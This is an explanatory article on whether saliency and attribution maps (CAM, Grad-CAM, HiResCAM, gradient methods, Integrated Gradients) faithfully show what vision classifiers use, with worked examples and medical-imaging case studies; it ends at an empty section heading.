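# Reliability of saliency and attribution maps as explanations of neural vision models

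## What an attribution map is and what it claims

An attribution map, or saliency map, is a heat map over an image that shows which parts mattered to a neural network's output. Most of these networks are image classifiers, which give a score to each of a fixed set of classes, such as "greyhound" or "pneumonia". *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the task as choosing one class and giving every input value a number for its contribution to that class's score. The numbers form the map when they are arranged in the shape of the picture. Red usually marks the parts that raised the score, and blue the parts that lowered it.

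*Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, lists many names for these maps, including sensitivity map, pixel attribution map and feature relevance. A map's name is a poor guide to what it measures, so it helps to know a little about what happens inside the network.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The Stanford course slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), *Image Classification with CNNs*, use a 32 by 32 pixel image, which has 3,072 numbers. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products, once per class. Ten classes need ten sets of 3,072 weights and yield ten raw scores, called logits. A last step turns the logits into probabilities.

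That classifier is weak because it can learn only one template per class. A convolutional network instead slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. The textbook chapter *Convolutions for Images* applies a filter of two weights, 1 and −1, to an image of white columns (value 1) and black columns (value 0). The result is 0 where two neighbouring pixels are equal, 1 where white changes to black, and −1 where black changes to white. These results form a feature map, here of vertical edges. In a real network, training finds the weights, and each convolutional layer has many filters. In the Stanford example, six filters turn the 32-by-32 picture into six 28-by-28 feature maps.

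A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows the filters and replaces every negative number with zero. In the edge example, it would keep the white-to-black edges and erase the others. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Later layers run their filters over the feature maps of earlier ones, so each value depends on a wider area of the picture. First-layer filters often respond to edges and contrasting colours, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

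The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input value changes slightly. Backpropagation works from the output back through the layers and computes the gradient for all inputs in one pass. Engineers mainly use it in training, to work out how to adjust each weight. The gradient for the pixels has one number per input value, so researchers can display it as an image. Backpropagation also takes less computation than altering the inputs one at a time, which requires at least one run of the model per input, as *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out.

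According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers have since taken over. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model adds information about each patch's position, plus one extra vector, the classification token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the picture. Each layer then applies attention, which computes a set of weights over all the vectors for every vector and uses those weights to mix information between them. The model computes the logits from the final state of the classification token. Attention can combine information from opposite corners of the picture in the first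 layer, whereas a convolution combines only neighbouring values. After a few layers, the vector that began as the top-left patch may hold information from anywhere in the picture.

People also display attention weights, which are numbers attached to patches, as heat maps. These weights are not gradients and do not measure contributions to the score. Researchers, mostly those working on language models, have long disputed whether attention weights explain anything. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts how one team found quite different attention weights that left the output almost unchanged, another team rejected the test, and later work failed to settle the matter.

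### Two meanings of "importance"

A linear model with three inputs computes f = 3a − 2b + 0c. When a = 1, b = 4 and c = 9, the output is 3 − 8 + 0 = −5. Which input is the most important?

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the input | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Sensitivity (the gradient) | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Contribution (gradient times value) | 3 | −8 | 0 |

Input a is the most important by sensitivity, because a small change to it moves the output more than the same change to b or c. Input b is the most important by contribution, because it lowered the output by 8, while a raised it by only 3. Input c has the largest value but scores zero on both measures.

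Sensitivity is how the score would change if an input changed slightly, while contribution is how much of the score is due to that input's current value. Ancona and colleagues call these local and global attribution, and illustrate them with money. Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into an investment that returns 1.05 times what goes in and $1,000 into another that returns ten times. The next dollar should go to the second investment, even though the first produced $105,000 of the $115,000 final capital. Both measures are correct, but confusing them would lead to a bad investment decision.

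Measuring contribution, unlike sensitivity, requires a baseline, which is a reference input that represents the absence of evidence. The table uses a baseline of zero for all three inputs. The contributions then sum to −5, which equals the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. With a baseline of 1 for every input, the contributions become 0, −6 and 0, so a no longer contributes, even though the model and the input are the same. For images, the usual baseline is black or grey. If it is black, a method that multiplies the gradient by the difference from the baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the model used the darkness of that region.

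In a linear model, one measure can be converted to the other by multiplying, but this is harder in real networks. For example, the function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, so a sensitivity map would leave x blank, even though x accounts for the whole score of 1 relative to a baseline of zero. The textbook chapter calls this saturation, and it can be expected wherever a network already has more evidence than is required for its output.

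*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that, for piecewise-linear models, a class that includes ordinary ReLU networks, no map can satisfy both completeness and even a weak version of the local notion. This is because a linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters, the weights and a constant, while a map has only D numbers to describe them with.

Attribution is also difficult when inputs interact. If f = a × b and both inputs equal 1, setting either one to zero reduces the score from 1 to 0. Each input is therefore responsible for the whole score, but the map has a total of only 1 to divide between them. Ancona and colleagues prove that the contribution methods they study predict the effect of removing any set of inputs only when the model behaves linearly. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a similar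 condition as an assumption behind every heat map, namely that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They report this assumption without endorsing it, and for a deep network it is at best approximately true.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about language models, distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, and most disputes over image maps depend on this distinction. A faithful explanation reflects what the model used, while a plausible one convinces people, and neither property guarantees the other. A heat map is generally plausible if it highlights the regions people expected.

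A plausible but unfaithful map is easy to build. For example, a program could outline tumours in scans without using the classifier it is supposed to explain. Its maps would always mark the lesion, and a radiologist would rate them highly. But they would be the same for a classifier that ignored the tumour and relied on the hospital's name in the corner of the scan.

Much of the medical literature nonetheless judges maps by which part of the image they highlight. *FLIFuse*, a paper on pneumonia in chest X-rays, argues that its model is interpretable because its heat maps match the typical appearance of the disease. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 maps from an older type of network and found that 37 highlighted the slice of the scan that contained the lesion and none pointed to the lesion's core. That result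 is useful if the aim is to locate lesions, but it doesn't establish whether the maps were bad or the network really was using something else.

The reverse case, a map that is implausible but faithful, has occurred in practice. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 as several published systems had, with positive and negative X-rays drawn from different sources. The networks lost about half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The maps often highlighted laterality markers, the small labels outside the lungs that show which side of the patient is which. No radiologist would diagnose COVID-19 from these markers. To test whether the networks used them, the team swapped the markers between positive and negative images. A marker in the style of the positive images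 raised the predicted odds of disease, and the swap had a larger effect than exchanging random patches of the same size. This showed that the networks used the highlighted markers, which the maps alone could not establish.

A faithful map may still omit much of the evidence a model uses. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 images from one system. The network's heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but the researchers had scaled the maps to show only the strongest regions. When they checked the 49 regions separately, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token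 would probably have changed the network's predictions very little.

It is hard to tell by eye whether a map is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot do it, because anyone who knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Ancona and colleagues add that visual inspection favours methods whose maps match human expectations, and may penalise those that reflect the network more closely. In an example from the textbook chapter, a standard network labelled a photograph of a dog sitting by a book "greyhound". A gradient map highlighted the dog and some patches around the book, while Grad-CAM, a popular kind of class activation map, highlighted only the book. The gradient map looks better, but a viewer cannot tell from the images which map more accurately shows what the network used.

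A map can make its users more accurate even if it has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task.

That leaves indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because different tests can support different conclusions. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

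### What people want from the maps

How faithful a map has to be depends on its use. One use is checking a single prediction. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, readers got a heat map with each of the AI's outputs so that they could check whether the right area of the X-ray had contributed to the output. This use makes it easy to accept any map that highlights a plausible area.

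A second use is the search for spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but which the model is not meant to use. A common example, repeated by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* looked for such features with two kinds of map. Both highlighted clinically relevant regions of the lungs, and the finer-grained gradient maps also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and annotations. The paper says only that these highlights may reflect shortcuts, which is about as much as a map can show without a further experiment like DeGrave and colleagues' swap.

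People also use attribution maps to decide whether to rely on a model at all. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as a means to justify their clinical decisions. Plausible but unfaithful maps do the most harm here, because they give people unwarranted confidence in a model. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with the example of a judge who reads an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

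Finally, some researchers hope to learn from the model. *Reading Race* (2021) describes networks that could recognise a patient's racial identity from medical images. To find where in the body this information lay, the researchers made Grad-CAM maps for five radiologists to examine, then masked the highlighted regions and tested the model again. In work like this, plausibility can't serve even as a rough guide, because nobody knows beforehand what a sensible map would look like.

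Researchers disagree about what attribution maps can do. Some hold that class activation maps can be trusted if the network meets certain conditions. Others also trust other methods with sound mathematical foundations, including those based on gradients, on passing relevance back through the layers, and on masking parts of the image. Sceptics argue that no attribution map can answer the questions people use it to answer. A fourth group treats the maps as a first step, which shows where to look but does not identify the feature there.

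## The case for class activation maps

The best argument for class activation maps is that, in some networks, the map is a step in calculating the score. These networks calculate a class's score by adding up one number for each region of the picture, so the map can show those numbers without guesswork. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original method, CAM. Later methods extend it to other networks, where the argument is weaker.

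### How CAM divides up the score

The last convolutional layer of a classifier produces a stack of small feature maps, often 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells. A high value in a cell means roughly that some visual pattern is present in that part of the picture. CAM requires that only two steps follow this layer. First, global average pooling reduces each feature map to the average of its cells. A linear layer then multiplies each average by a weight for the class and adds up the products to get that class's logit.

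Let fₖ(i) be the value of feature map k at cell i, and let wₖ be the weight that connects this feature map to the class. Leaving out the constant that turns a sum into an average, the score is:

score = Σₖ wₖ [Σᵢ fₖ(i)] = Σᵢ [Σₖ wₖ fₖ(i)]

The first version pools the cells and then applies the weights, as the network does. The second applies the weights in each cell and then adds up the cells. Both give the same total because the order of addition doesn't matter. The last bracket is the class activation map. It has one number per cell, and these numbers sum to the score. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture.

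CAM therefore measures contribution rather than sensitivity, and it satisfies completeness for a baseline in which every feature map is zero. Saturation can't distort the map, because every step from the feature maps to the logit is linear. The map also depends on the chosen class. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below it.

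However, many networks don't have this structure. VGG, a popular network of the time, ends in several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Zhou and colleagues replaced such layers in three networks with a convolutional layer, pooling and a linear layer, then retrained the modified networks on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Accuracy usually fell by one or two percentage points. AlexNet, an older network, lost more until the team added two further convolutional layers.

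The networks could locate objects without any training on locations. The team drew a box around the largest region where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum. With this rule and five guesses per image, their best network failed to name and locate the object in 42.9% of test images. A somewhat more elaborate rule for choosing boxes lowered the error to 37.1%. Among networks trained with boxes, AlexNet had an error of 34.2%, and GoogLeNet, on which the team had based its best network, had an error of 26.7%.

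This is an impressive result, but it mostly shows that networks tend to recognise objects from parts of the objects themselves. The argument that CAM is faithful rests on the algebra, and would be just as strong if the network had recognised boats by the water and the boxes had all been wrong.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild and retrain the network. In most architectures no single weight connects a feature map to a class, so Grad-CAM uses gradients to construct one:

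1. Run the image through the network and choose a class.
2. Backpropagate from that class's logit to the last convolutional layer. This gives a gradient for every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map, which leaves one weight per feature map.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results, cell by cell.
5. Apply a ReLU, which sets negative cells to zero.
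6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and rescale its values for display.

If αₖ is the average gradient for feature map k, the map at cell i is ReLU(Σₖ αₖ fₖ(i)). This is CAM's formula with αₖ in place of wₖ, plus the ReLU.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. Without it, the error in locating objects with a single guess rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But the ReLU also hides any evidence against the class.

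Rescaling a map hides how strong the evidence for a class is. In one demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a cat and a dog too slightly for a person to notice, and the network then gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the two animals almost none. Grad-CAM still located both animals. The Grad-CAM paper presents this as robustness, but it also means that the map for a class with almost no probability can look as vivid as the map for the class the network predicts.

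Grad-CAM's main advantage is that it works for any convolutional network with a differentiable output, including systems that caption pictures or answer questions about them. It needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. When one question-answering system was given a photograph of a fire hydrant, the map for the answer "red" highlighted the hydrant's lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its cap.

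Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether the maps were faithful. They masked patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the score changed, and compared these changes with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a gradient method that produces finer-grained maps. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than existing methods. However, 0.254 is low on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. CAM's lower score is also odd, because CAM is exact for the networks it was designed for. Masking pixels and dividing a score among cells are different operations, so this test is probably too indirect to rank methods with such close results.

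More persuasive evidence comes from a classifier that the team trained to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It reached only 82% accuracy on new test images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, so the team checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the classifier, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. Counting the images would have revealed the same imbalance, but the maps gave the team a reason to count, and the retraining result supported the interpretation that the classifier had relied on faces and hairstyles.

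Researchers still routinely use Grad-CAM. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, used it to check that their classifier relied on the signing hand rather than the background. They added a deletion and insertion test and a randomization test so that they didn't have to judge the maps by appearance. Grad-CAM passed an influential early randomization test in 2018, which helped its reputation.

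### What averaging loses

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to the third step, averaging. A network can use the same pattern differently in different places. For example, a patch of blue might be evidence for "aeroplane" near the top of a picture and evidence against it near the bottom. A fully connected layer directly after the feature maps can learn this difference because it has a separate weight for each cell. Grad-CAM replaces each map's weights with their average, so it can only scale the whole map up or down, or reverse its sign everywhere.

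A small example has one feature map of four cells, [[2, 1], [0, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row. The final layer's weights for the class are [[3, −2], [1, 0]]. The network multiplies each cell by its weight and adds the products.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Weight (also the gradient) | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 | |
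| True contribution | 6 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

The true contributions are [[6, −2], [0, 0]], and the score is 4. The average gradient is (3 − 2 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 0.5 and gets [[1, 0.5], [0, 0.5]]. This correctly highlights the top left cell, but it also gives the same positive value to the top right cell, which lowered the score by 2, and the bottom right cell, which had no effect because its weight is zero. The ReLU doesn't help, because the averaging has already removed the minus sign.

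HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's alternative, skips the averaging. It multiplies each cell's gradient by that cell's activation and adds up the results across feature maps. In the example, the gradients are the weights, so HiResCAM gives [[6, −2], [0, 0]], exactly the terms that the network added up. The usual ReLU for display would leave only the top left cell, which correctly shows what raised the score but hides that the top right cell lowered it.

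All three methods give the same map, up to scale, on CAM's own architecture, because global average pooling gives every cell of a feature map the same influence on the score. Suppose the same four cells go through average pooling and then a single weight of 2. The average is 1 and the score is 2. Each cell's gradient is 2 / 4 = 0.5, so averaging the gradients doesn't change them. CAM gives [[4, 2], [0, 2]], while Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give [[1, 0.5], [0, 0.5]], which is CAM's map divided by 4. Grad-CAM also gave this map for the network in the table. In effect, Grad-CAM treats a network as if it ended in average pooling, and its map is exact when the network does end that way.

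The objection therefore matters less in practice than the title of Draelos and Carin's paper suggests. They list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, all widely used, as examples of CAM's architecture. For these networks, the choice between the three methods makes no difference at the last convolutional layer. The choice does matter for networks like VGG and for maps made from earlier layers.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed how badly averaging can go wrong in a trained network. They modified a VGG-style network so that the bottom 54 of an image's 224 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, could not affect its output. They did this by fixing at zero all the weights that connected the lower nine of the 14 rows of cells to the first fully connected layer. The correct class was still among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of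 ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4% without the change.

The team then made 200 pictures with two animals of the same kind, one of them mostly in the unseen strip, and measured what percentage of each map's total strength fell in the strip. A uniform map would score about 49%. On the 100 pictures made by combining two photographs, Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% and HiResCAM scored exactly zero. The other six methods, which all use one weight per feature map, scored between 19.9% and 51.7%. A viewer of the Grad-CAM maps could easily have concluded that the network used both animals.

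This network is contrived, and few real ones ignore a whole strip of the image. But the experiment shows that a map can highlight a region that had no influence on the output, even when the software has no bugs and the picture is ordinary.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights exactly the cells that raised the score if the map comes from the last convolutional layer and a single fully connected layer follows it. With several fully connected layers, as in VGG, the ReLUs between them make the score a nonlinear function of the feature maps. Multiplying gradients by activations may then not reproduce the terms of the score, and the saturation problem can return. HiResCAM scored zero in the unseen strip because the gradients there were zero, but the rest of its map may still be inexact.

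Draelos and Carin acknowledge that they knew of no gradient-based method that could guarantee class-specific maps for every convolutional network. For sensitive uses, they recommend choosing a network that meets the conditions for this guarantee. This is sensible, but it makes the case for class activation maps depend on the choice of network, which is little help to someone who has to audit an existing one.

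Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee applies to cells, whereas a viewer sees a heat map over pixels. A cell's receptive field is the area of the image it depends on. According to *receptive field*, the documentation for a software library (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019), the receptive field at the end of ResNet-50 is 483 pixels wide, while neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart. The usual input is 224 pixels wide, so even a corner cell can depend on every pixel in the picture, although the enlarged map shows it as a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels in the corner.

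In practice, the pixels near the centre of a receptive field matter most. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains that a central pixel can influence a cell through many more paths across the layers than a pixel at the edge can. For simplified networks, the paper shows that influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. The width of this curve grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. This supports Draelos and Carin's view that enlarging the map is acceptable because typical networks preserve spatial relationships. However, this is only a tendency, and the paper also reports that the effective area can grow during training.

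The mismatch can be large. In the network with the unseen strip, HiResCAM left the bottom 61% of the picture blank, although only the bottom 24% had no influence. The 37% in between affected the output through the receptive fields of cells higher up. HiResCAM had assigned the contributions to the right cells, but the enlarged map put them in the wrong part of the picture. Similarly, the map in the earlier example shows that the top left cell added 6 to the score, but not that the pixels underneath it did.

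### Faithful maps and good outlines

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs in which people have outlined 20 kinds of object. They used variants of a ResNet and a DenseNet without global average pooling, because the two methods would have produced identical maps with it. The results therefore show how far the methods can diverge, but they do not measure how often Grad-CAM misleads users of standard ResNets and DenseNets.

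The first measure was the distance between each map and the locations that the network used. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, but this isn't really an experimental finding, because its map is provably identical to the reference. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both in the ResNet.

Grad-CAM outlined objects slightly better than HiResCAM. Each score is the area shared by the map and the object's true outline, as a percentage of the area they cover together. In the ResNet, Grad-CAM scored 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1%. In the DenseNet, they scored 29.4% and 28.9%.

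They also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method had made each map. Five workers answered each question about each pair.

| Question | Classes in which workers chose Grad-CAM more often |
|---|---|
| Which highlight is bigger? | 16 of 20 |
| Which is smoother or rounder? | 20 of 20 |
| Which is more focused on the named object? | 18 of 20 |

For sofas, workers judged Grad-CAM more focused on the object 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13%. Grad-CAM's maps were therefore more plausible, even though they are less faithful. This is probably because classifiers often rely on small, distinctive parts of an object, and Grad-CAM's averaging spreads the highlight over more of it.

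Draelos and Carin conclude that nobody should judge an explanation by how well it outlines the object, because the network may have used something else. This seems right, and it also applies to the object-finding results of Zhou and colleagues and of Selvaraju and colleagues. Draelos and Carin also argue that the only way to know whether a method is faithful to a type of network is to prove it. That is too strong, because the unseen-strip experiment revealed a failure of Grad-CAM without a proof about the trained network, and experiments are the only option for the many networks that no proof covers.

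Grad-CAM's errors can also make a network look worse than it is. Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans with lung abnormalities where HiResCAM highlighted the lungs but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected a network that was using the right organ. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how common they are.

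### Later variants

Most later methods keep Grad-CAM's single weight per feature map but calculate it differently. Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients and adjusts them with higher-order derivatives, mainly to handle images with several objects of the same class. Score-CAM uses no gradients and instead enlarges each feature map, masks the image with it, and bases the weight on the masked image's score. This measures a feature map's effect more directly, but it takes one run of the network per feature map, and a layer can have hundreds. Neither change addresses the averaging problem. In the unseen-strip experiment, Grad-CAM++ scored 28.8%, worse than Grad-CAM, and Score-CAM scored 19.9%.

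*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) lets the weights vary from cell to cell. It arranges the gradients in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map, then uses singular value decomposition to break the table into simple patterns ordered by strength. It uses the strongest one to three patterns as weights. Keeping every pattern would give HiResCAM, and forcing the weights to be uniform across cells would give Grad-CAM. The method then combines the map from the last layer with one from an earlier layer that has smaller cells.

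On 859 brain scans with tumours, the strongest point of the SVD-Fusion map fell inside the tumour 43.3% of the time, compared with 25.4% for HiResCAM and 19.9% for Grad-CAM. The gap was much smaller on PASCAL VOC, where the objects are larger and the rates were 94.7%, 91.4% and 89.0%, respectively.

These figures measure success at finding tumours and objects, so they don't show that the method is more faithful. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that even the single strongest pattern approximates the gradients at least as well as Grad-CAM's uniform weights do. But HiResCAM has no error by the same measure, and the strongest pattern retains only 30–35% of the gradients' energy (the sum of their squares). SVD-Fusion loses some accuracy about the gradients to produce a more concentrated map.

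The size of the cells also limits a map's precision, because no choice of weights can show where inside a cell a target lies. In the paper, pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of the image on average, or 0.9 of a cell in the last layer's 8 by 8 grid. Grad-CAM's strongest point fell inside these tumours in 1.3% of scans and HiResCAM's in 5.7%. Adding a layer with a 30 by 30 grid raised SVD-Fusion's figure from 7.3% to 27.7%. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that the last layer alone is enough only if the target covers at least about four cells. For smaller targets, an earlier layer gives a sharper map, but Draelos and Carin's proof covers only the last layer.

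## The case for gradient, relevance and masking methods

Class activation maps are exact only when a network ends in the right kind of layer, and then only for that layer's coarse cells. Most other attribution methods work on a wider range of networks, and many of them score individual pixels. The arguments for trusting these methods differ. Some rely on calculus, some on rules for how the scores should add up, and some on covering part of the image and running the network again.

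### Gradients and their refinements

The simplest method displays the gradient itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified it by comparison with a linear classifier, S(x) = w·x + b, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image x₀ it is approximately linear:

S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

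The map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel, using the largest of the three values for a colour pixel. The brightest pixels are the ones that need to change least to affect the score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and they used a simple procedure to draw boxes around the highlighted objects. Their entry in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike theirs, was trained on bounding boxes.

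This justification is sound but narrow. The gradient is exactly right about very small changes and guarantees nothing about larger ones.

Gradient times input, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ, is meant to measure how much each pixel contributes to the score S, instead of how sensitive the score is to that pixel. It is exact for a linear model. The products also sum to the score in a ReLU network without biases (the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums), because doubling every pixel then doubles the score. Multiplying by the input makes maps sharper, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) warn in *SmoothGrad* that the sharpness may come from the photograph. A black-and-white edge there can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none.

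Guided backpropagation changes the gradient itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted to see which patterns excite a given neuron, and negative gradients correspond to neurons that reduce its activation. Their method therefore drops these gradients at every ReLU on the way back:

Rₗ = Rₗ₊₁ × [fₗ > 0] × [Rₗ₊₁ > 0]

Here R is the signal passing backwards, f is the activation, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation uses only the first bracket. For example, if the score is ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), with a = 3 and b = 1, the gradient is 1 for a and −1 for b. Guided backpropagation gives 1 and 0, so b disappears from the map even though it lowered the score.

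Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that guided backpropagation does not produce a true gradient. They argued for it mainly on plausibility, because its pictures were sharper and easier to recognise than those from earlier methods. Plausibility turned out to be a poor guide to whether the maps reflect what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that these maps barely change when random numbers replace the network's weights.

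SmoothGrad tries to remove the speckle that makes plain gradient maps hard to read. Smilkov and colleagues accept that the speckle could be faithful, because scattered pixels might really matter to the network. But they also found another possible cause. When they moved an image by a distance too small for a person to see, the gradient at one pixel fluctuated sharply, although the classification stayed correct throughout. If the gradient varies this much between images that look identical, its average over a neighbourhood is probably more informative than its value at one point. SmoothGrad estimates this average from n noisy copies of the image:

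SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

M is the gradient map. Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values generally worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

This is a good argument that the average describes sensitivity better. The evidence that it explains the classification better is weaker, because the team judged 200 images by eye and preferred maps that concentrated on the object. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, add that the average is the exact gradient of the network's mean score over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad is therefore faithful to a smoothed version of the network rather than the original. This no longer holds if the software takes absolute values before averaging.

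### Integrated Gradients

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) doubted that experiments could settle which method was right. If deleting the highest-ranked pixels lowers the network's score, the map may be correct, or the score may have fallen because the network was never trained on images with missing pixels. They therefore listed properties that attributions should have and looked for a method with all of them.

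Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, and follows a straight line to the actual image x. It averages the gradient along this line and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

With a black baseline, integrated gradients fades the image in from black and computes the gradient at each step. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough for the attributions to sum to within 5% of the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline.

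The earlier saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), shows why the averaging helps. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both the plain gradient and gradient times input assign x an attribution of 0. But on the path from a baseline of 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 1/2, so the attribution is (2 − 0) × 1/2 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

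For a linear model the gradient is w everywhere, so the attribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Adebayo and colleagues' derivation of this result mistakenly includes an extra factor of 1/2, which would make the attributions add up to only half the change in the output.

Integrated Gradients satisfies six axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the image and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this in the saturation example.
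- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Completeness: the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the gradient's effects along a path gives the total change.
- Dummy: a feature that the output doesn't depend on gets zero.
- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of several models that vote.
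- Symmetry: two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the image and the baseline.

A theorem from the economics of cost sharing shows that only path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry, though they acknowledge that averages over several paths can satisfy the axioms too. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives the straight-line method from other sets of axioms, but Sarpong and Commey point out that each derivation restricts the class of methods in advance.

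These results show that the methods assign attributions consistently, which is an advantage over methods chosen for how their maps look, but not that the attributions answer the user's question. Wang and colleagues note that such axioms may not be sufficient for a meaningful explanation, and sceptics cite theorems showing that complete and linear methods fail at some common uses.

A more practical argument for these methods is that they can help find faults in a network. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that classified molecules, several atoms in a molecule received identical scores even though they had different neighbours. The team traced this to a fault in the network's architecture, which made atoms of the same type contribute identically if they had the same number of bonds of each type. They could confirm this fault without relying on the attributions.

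### Choosing the baseline and the path

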